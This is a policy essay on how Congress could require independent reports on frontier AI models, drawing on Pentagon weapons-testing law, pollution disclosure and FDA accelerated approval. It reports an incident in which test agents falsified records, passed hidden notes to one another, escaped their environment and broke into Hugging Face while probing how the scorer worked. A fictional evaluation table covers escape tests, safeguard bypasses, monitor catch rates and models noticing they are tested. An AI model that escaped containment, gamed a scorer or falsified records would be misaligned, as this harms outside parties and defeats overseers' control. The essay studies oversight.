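CAISI is the most obvious candidate in the United States. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also let it assess models after release.

But developers take part voluntarily, so a company that expects a bad report can decline. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small. The Pentagon's testing office had spent about $389 million in fiscal 2025 by late May, roughly 26 times as much. The comparison is rough, since weapons tests can require physical trials such as sinking a ship, but the gap is large. The cuts at the testing office showed that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee the staff to carry it out.

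CAISI also has little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but its evaluations seem to have mattered little in a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A right to report directly to Congress would let CAISI present its findings to lawmakers as well as the department. To be as independent as the testing office, CAISI would also need a right to see developers' records and a rule barring anyone in the department from editing its reports.

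The National Security Agency (NSA) has a larger role in the voluntary reviews set up by the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for which models are reviewed and decides whether a model meets it. The Cato Institute (2026) criticized plans to keep the criteria and the companies' names secret. An agency working under those terms could brief Congress, but outsiders could not judge its reports.

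Independent researchers could do some of the work. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the behavior of its agents in July. They spent six days at the company, took no payment and had unusually good access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they worked under terms that a director of the testing office would not have to accept. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They did not see the company's own report before it came out.

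The weapons law offers a way to handle conflicts of interest. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the director may not hire advisers to help evaluate a system that they helped develop or test for a military service or another contractor. The director can waive the rule after finding in writing that the adviser will be impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked with the developers, so a strict ban could exclude much of the group. Written waivers would at least show Congress which advisers had conflicts.

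### The Hugging Face break-in

Besides falsifying records, the agents in the ExploitGym test got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

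The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column is based on a hypothetical law that would require a report whenever agents seriously breach the limits of a test environment.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Report due at release? | Report due after a serious breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Agents in training left notes for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet | No | Possibly |
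| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | No | Possibly |
| July 5 | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the store, and shut it down | No | Yes |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | No | Nothing new to report |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | No | Yes, once somebody noticed |
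| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident | No | Yes |

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. A reporting duty that begins at release would therefore not have covered that model. Extending the duty to internal use might not have helped either, because the prototype was being tested rather than used for the company's work.

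The weapons law has the same gap, so no one has to send Congress an early fielding report if a missile flies off course during a trial. But a missile test range is surrounded by miles of empty land or sea, whereas a single software fault may give AI agents in a test environment access to the internet.

Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) argues more broadly that oversight should span development and use rather than rely on release. It cites CAISI's own view that monitoring after release is crucial. METR has suggested starting from incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would log misbehavior by their agents, and independent researchers would ideally investigate the worst cases or review the company's investigation.

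A legal incident trigger requiring notice within 48 hours might have made a difference in July. An outside body could have learned of the July 5 discovery by the day OpenAI resumed testing and asked whether the new controls were strong enough, although it couldn't have ordered the company to wait. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not then grasp the significance of the agents' messages. The company might therefore have reported a broken server and left out the messages, which mattered most.

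A reporting duty for AI would therefore need at least two triggers, one for putting a model into use and one for a serious breach during development or testing. The first trigger alone would not have covered the clearest warning of 2026.

### Reports on short-lived models

An early fielding report on a warship can be a year late and still describe a ship in service, but AI models change much faster. When ChatGPT became available to Pentagon staff in August 2026, it ran on one version of OpenAI's model, and a person familiar with the work said a newer version would follow soon.

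If a developer replaces a model after L days and the report takes d days, the share of the model's life that remains when the report arrives is 1 − d/L. For a model replaced after 90 days, a report that takes three weeks leaves 77 percent of its life, and one that takes two months leaves 33 percent. The report on the Next Generation Jammer came four months after fielding. A report that slow would arrive after this model had been replaced, so "as soon as practicable" would be a poor deadline for AI.

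A fixed limit of 15 business days, like the one in the EU code of practice, would be more useful, but it would leave little time for testing. The body would have to start with whatever evidence existed on the day of release. It could save time by building on its report about the previous model and testing what had changed.

Even a late report can have some value, because a new model may have the same faults as its predecessor. The E-2D radar plane, for example, had reliability problems through three software packages. But training can also remove a weakness or create a new one, so the report should list which findings testers have checked on the current version.

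Whether anyone can still act depends on how the developer distributes the model. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company can restrict or withdraw it. The government's move against Mythos and Fable shows that a model can go offline after testing raises concerns. If the model has open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

A report on an open model could still help defenders. Hospitals could patch the kinds of software flaws the model finds easily, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. But to prevent harm, the report would have to come before release. Congress could require one ten days beforehand without giving the reporting body a veto, but this would not be an early fielding report in the Pentagon's sense.

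### Dangerous details and trade secrets

A useful report might explain how testers got past a model's safeguards or which steps of a biological attack the model can help with. Publishing those details would be reckless, so the usual remedy is to give the legislature a restricted report and publish a shorter version.

A similar arrangement for the Navy's ships has left outsiders unable to tell whether a ship has a cyber weakness or is missing a test. A public AI report could avoid some of this confusion by labeling each evaluation as not begun, unfinished, finished with the result published, or finished with the result withheld. These labels would not reveal to an attacker how to misuse the model.

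Secrecy about test results also protects a public model less than it protects a weapon, because anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot write malicious code, while an enemy can't run its own tests on an American destroyer's defenses. The public version of the report can omit the methods that succeeded, which are usually the dangerous part.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than developers may suggest. The body has to describe what the model did in a test, which it can do without publishing the training data or the model's design. Some results could still embarrass a company or help a rival, but the businesses that buy the model also have an interest in seeing them. The Cato Institute argues that published evaluations help a business that has deployed a model tell whether a failure came from its own mistake or from the model.

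### Pollution reports and early drug approvals

Other US regimes have tried disclosure without a veto, and early release with testing required afterward. Both approaches have longer public records than the weapons reports.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals must report each year how much they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site. The inventory does not require factories to release less, but from 1988 to 1999 reported releases of the chemicals it covered throughout that period fell by about 45 percent. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the agency first published the data,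 in 1989.

Some of the improvement existed only in the reports. Lori Bennear estimated that as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could reflect factories that had dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. If that share applied nationally, the real decline would be about 27 percent. The inventory can't be credited with all of that either, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

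The inventory suggests that disclosure can change behavior when the public can compare companies by a simple number. Pounds of a chemical work well for this, but AI has no equivalent unit of danger. The nearest substitute would be a table showing how many required evaluations each developer had left unfinished at release. It would be crude, since one missing test of biological risks may matter more than three other missing tests. The early fielding reports have had little chance to change behavior this way because so many are classified.

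Accelerated approval, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, is closer to early fielding. The agency can approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better. As with the mine-resistant trucks, the argument for speed is strong when people would die waiting.

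The confirming trials required after accelerated approval often run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval since 1992. Confirming trials were incomplete for 104, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 researchers reported that it had not worked in a large trial, and the agency withdrew approval in 2023. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 and found that, after more than five years, 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirming trials.

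These delays occurred even though the FDA can refuse approval at the start and withdraw it later. An AI body without either power should expect more unfinished tests. Since December 2022 the FDA has also been able to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants approval. The AI version would require every evaluation on the list to have begun, and to have a completion date, by the day of release. A twelve-year wait like Makena's would be many times longer than any current model stays in use.

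### Commercial models inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon is a large user of frontier AI. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a portal intended to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini came first and that Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026. The portal had 1.7 million users by July and hosted more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to Edwards (2026).

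The Pentagon wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide to a January strategy memo. The memo lists testing among possible "blockers" and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said of testing and other obstacles, "we are blowing up these barriers."

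The board can't waive the early fielding duty, because Congress wrote it into law. But the duty probably does not cover the portal. Under thresholds that Congress raised in December 2025, a program counts as major by cost only if it needs more than $1 billion for research and development or more than $4.5 billion for procurement. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were worth up to $200 million each, so all four together would total at most $800 million.

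Cost may not matter anyway, because the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* does not apply the cost test to automated information systems, which count as major programs only if the Secretary designates them. It also excludes programs on the rapid prototyping and fielding routes, certain business systems, and software bought through a separate route.

The director of the testing office could still designate the portal as a major program. The office has overseen ordinary office software before. Its oversight list of September 2025 includes the Defense Enterprise Office Solution, and DOT&E reported on the cyber defenses of that program's classified version in December 2024. The list predates GenAI.mil and has no entry named for Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok or Claude, although a broader entry on information technology could include such tools.

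Designation would leave two problems. First, the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test of "weapons, equipment, or munitions" to see whether they suit combat, and testing a chatbot that fills in travel forms hardly fits that definition. Second, the early fielding duty applies before a full-rate production decision, which a subscription to online software may never need. The law would fit much better if the Pentagon built the same chatbot into a major weapon to help choose targets, because the office would test the weapon with the model inside it.

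The office has done some work on AI at a smaller scale. In March 2025, it sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. One of its projects is developing and testing procedures for headquarters staff who use language models to summarize documents, with the aim of ensuring that saving time doesn't reduce accuracy. That project tests how people use the models, so it doesn't replace an evaluation of each model.

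Congress could try out an AI reporting duty on the portal before imposing one on the whole industry. As the customer, the Pentagon can demand access in its contracts, and the testing office already reports to the right committees. A short amendment could define operational use of a commercial model and drop the reference to full-rate production. But the office would need more people, and the trial would reveal little about models the Pentagon doesn't buy.

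### A report on an invented model

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model called Heron 3 with three of six required evaluations unfinished, and the law requires an independent evaluation office to report to Congress within 15 business days. The public page of that report follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Heron 3.0. Larkfield opened it to the public on March 2, 2027. It runs only on Larkfield's servers. |
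| Date of report | March 23, 2027, with evidence up to March 16. |
| Status of evaluations | Finished: cyberattack, escape from a test environment, resistance to misuse. Unfinished: help with biological weapons, the company's monitoring. Not begun: long tasks without supervision. |
| Cyberattack | Heron 3 broke into 31 of 40 practice networks. Heron 2 had broken into 19. |
| Escape | No escapes in 300 runs, so the true rate in similar runs is probably below 1 percent. In 84 runs the model wrote that it was probably in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. |
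| Misuse | Testers got forbidden instructions in 9 of 50 attempts. Larkfield changed its safeguards on March 12, and testers then succeeded in 2 of 50. |
| Biological weapons | Experts have finished two of four planned exercises. The office has no opinion yet. |
| Monitoring | Larkfield's monitors caught 17 of 20 planted violations. Another 30 trials remain. |
| Adequacy of testing | Adequate for cyberattack and misuse, partially adequate for escape, not adequate for the other three. |
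| Main unknown | Whether Heron 3 stays within its instructions when it works alone for more than an hour. Larkfield advertises it for tasks lasting a full day. |
| Access | The office used the public version and one without safeguards. Larkfield did not supply records of internal use before January. |
| Withheld | The requests that defeated the safeguards are in a restricted annex for Congress. |
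| Advice | Users should not leave Heron 3 unattended with access to payment, medical or industrial systems until testers finish the long-task evaluation. |
| Larkfield's comment | The company considers the cyberattack test unrealistic because the practice networks had no human defenders. |
| Next report | May 14, 2027, or within 15 business days of a new version, whichever comes first. |

The limit in the escape entry is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is 0.99 percent. If Heron 3 escaped at that rate, a test of 300 runs would still show no escapes one time in 20. With 200,000 similar runs a day, the same rate would mean almost 2,000 escapes a day, so 300 runs without an escape give little assurance at that scale.
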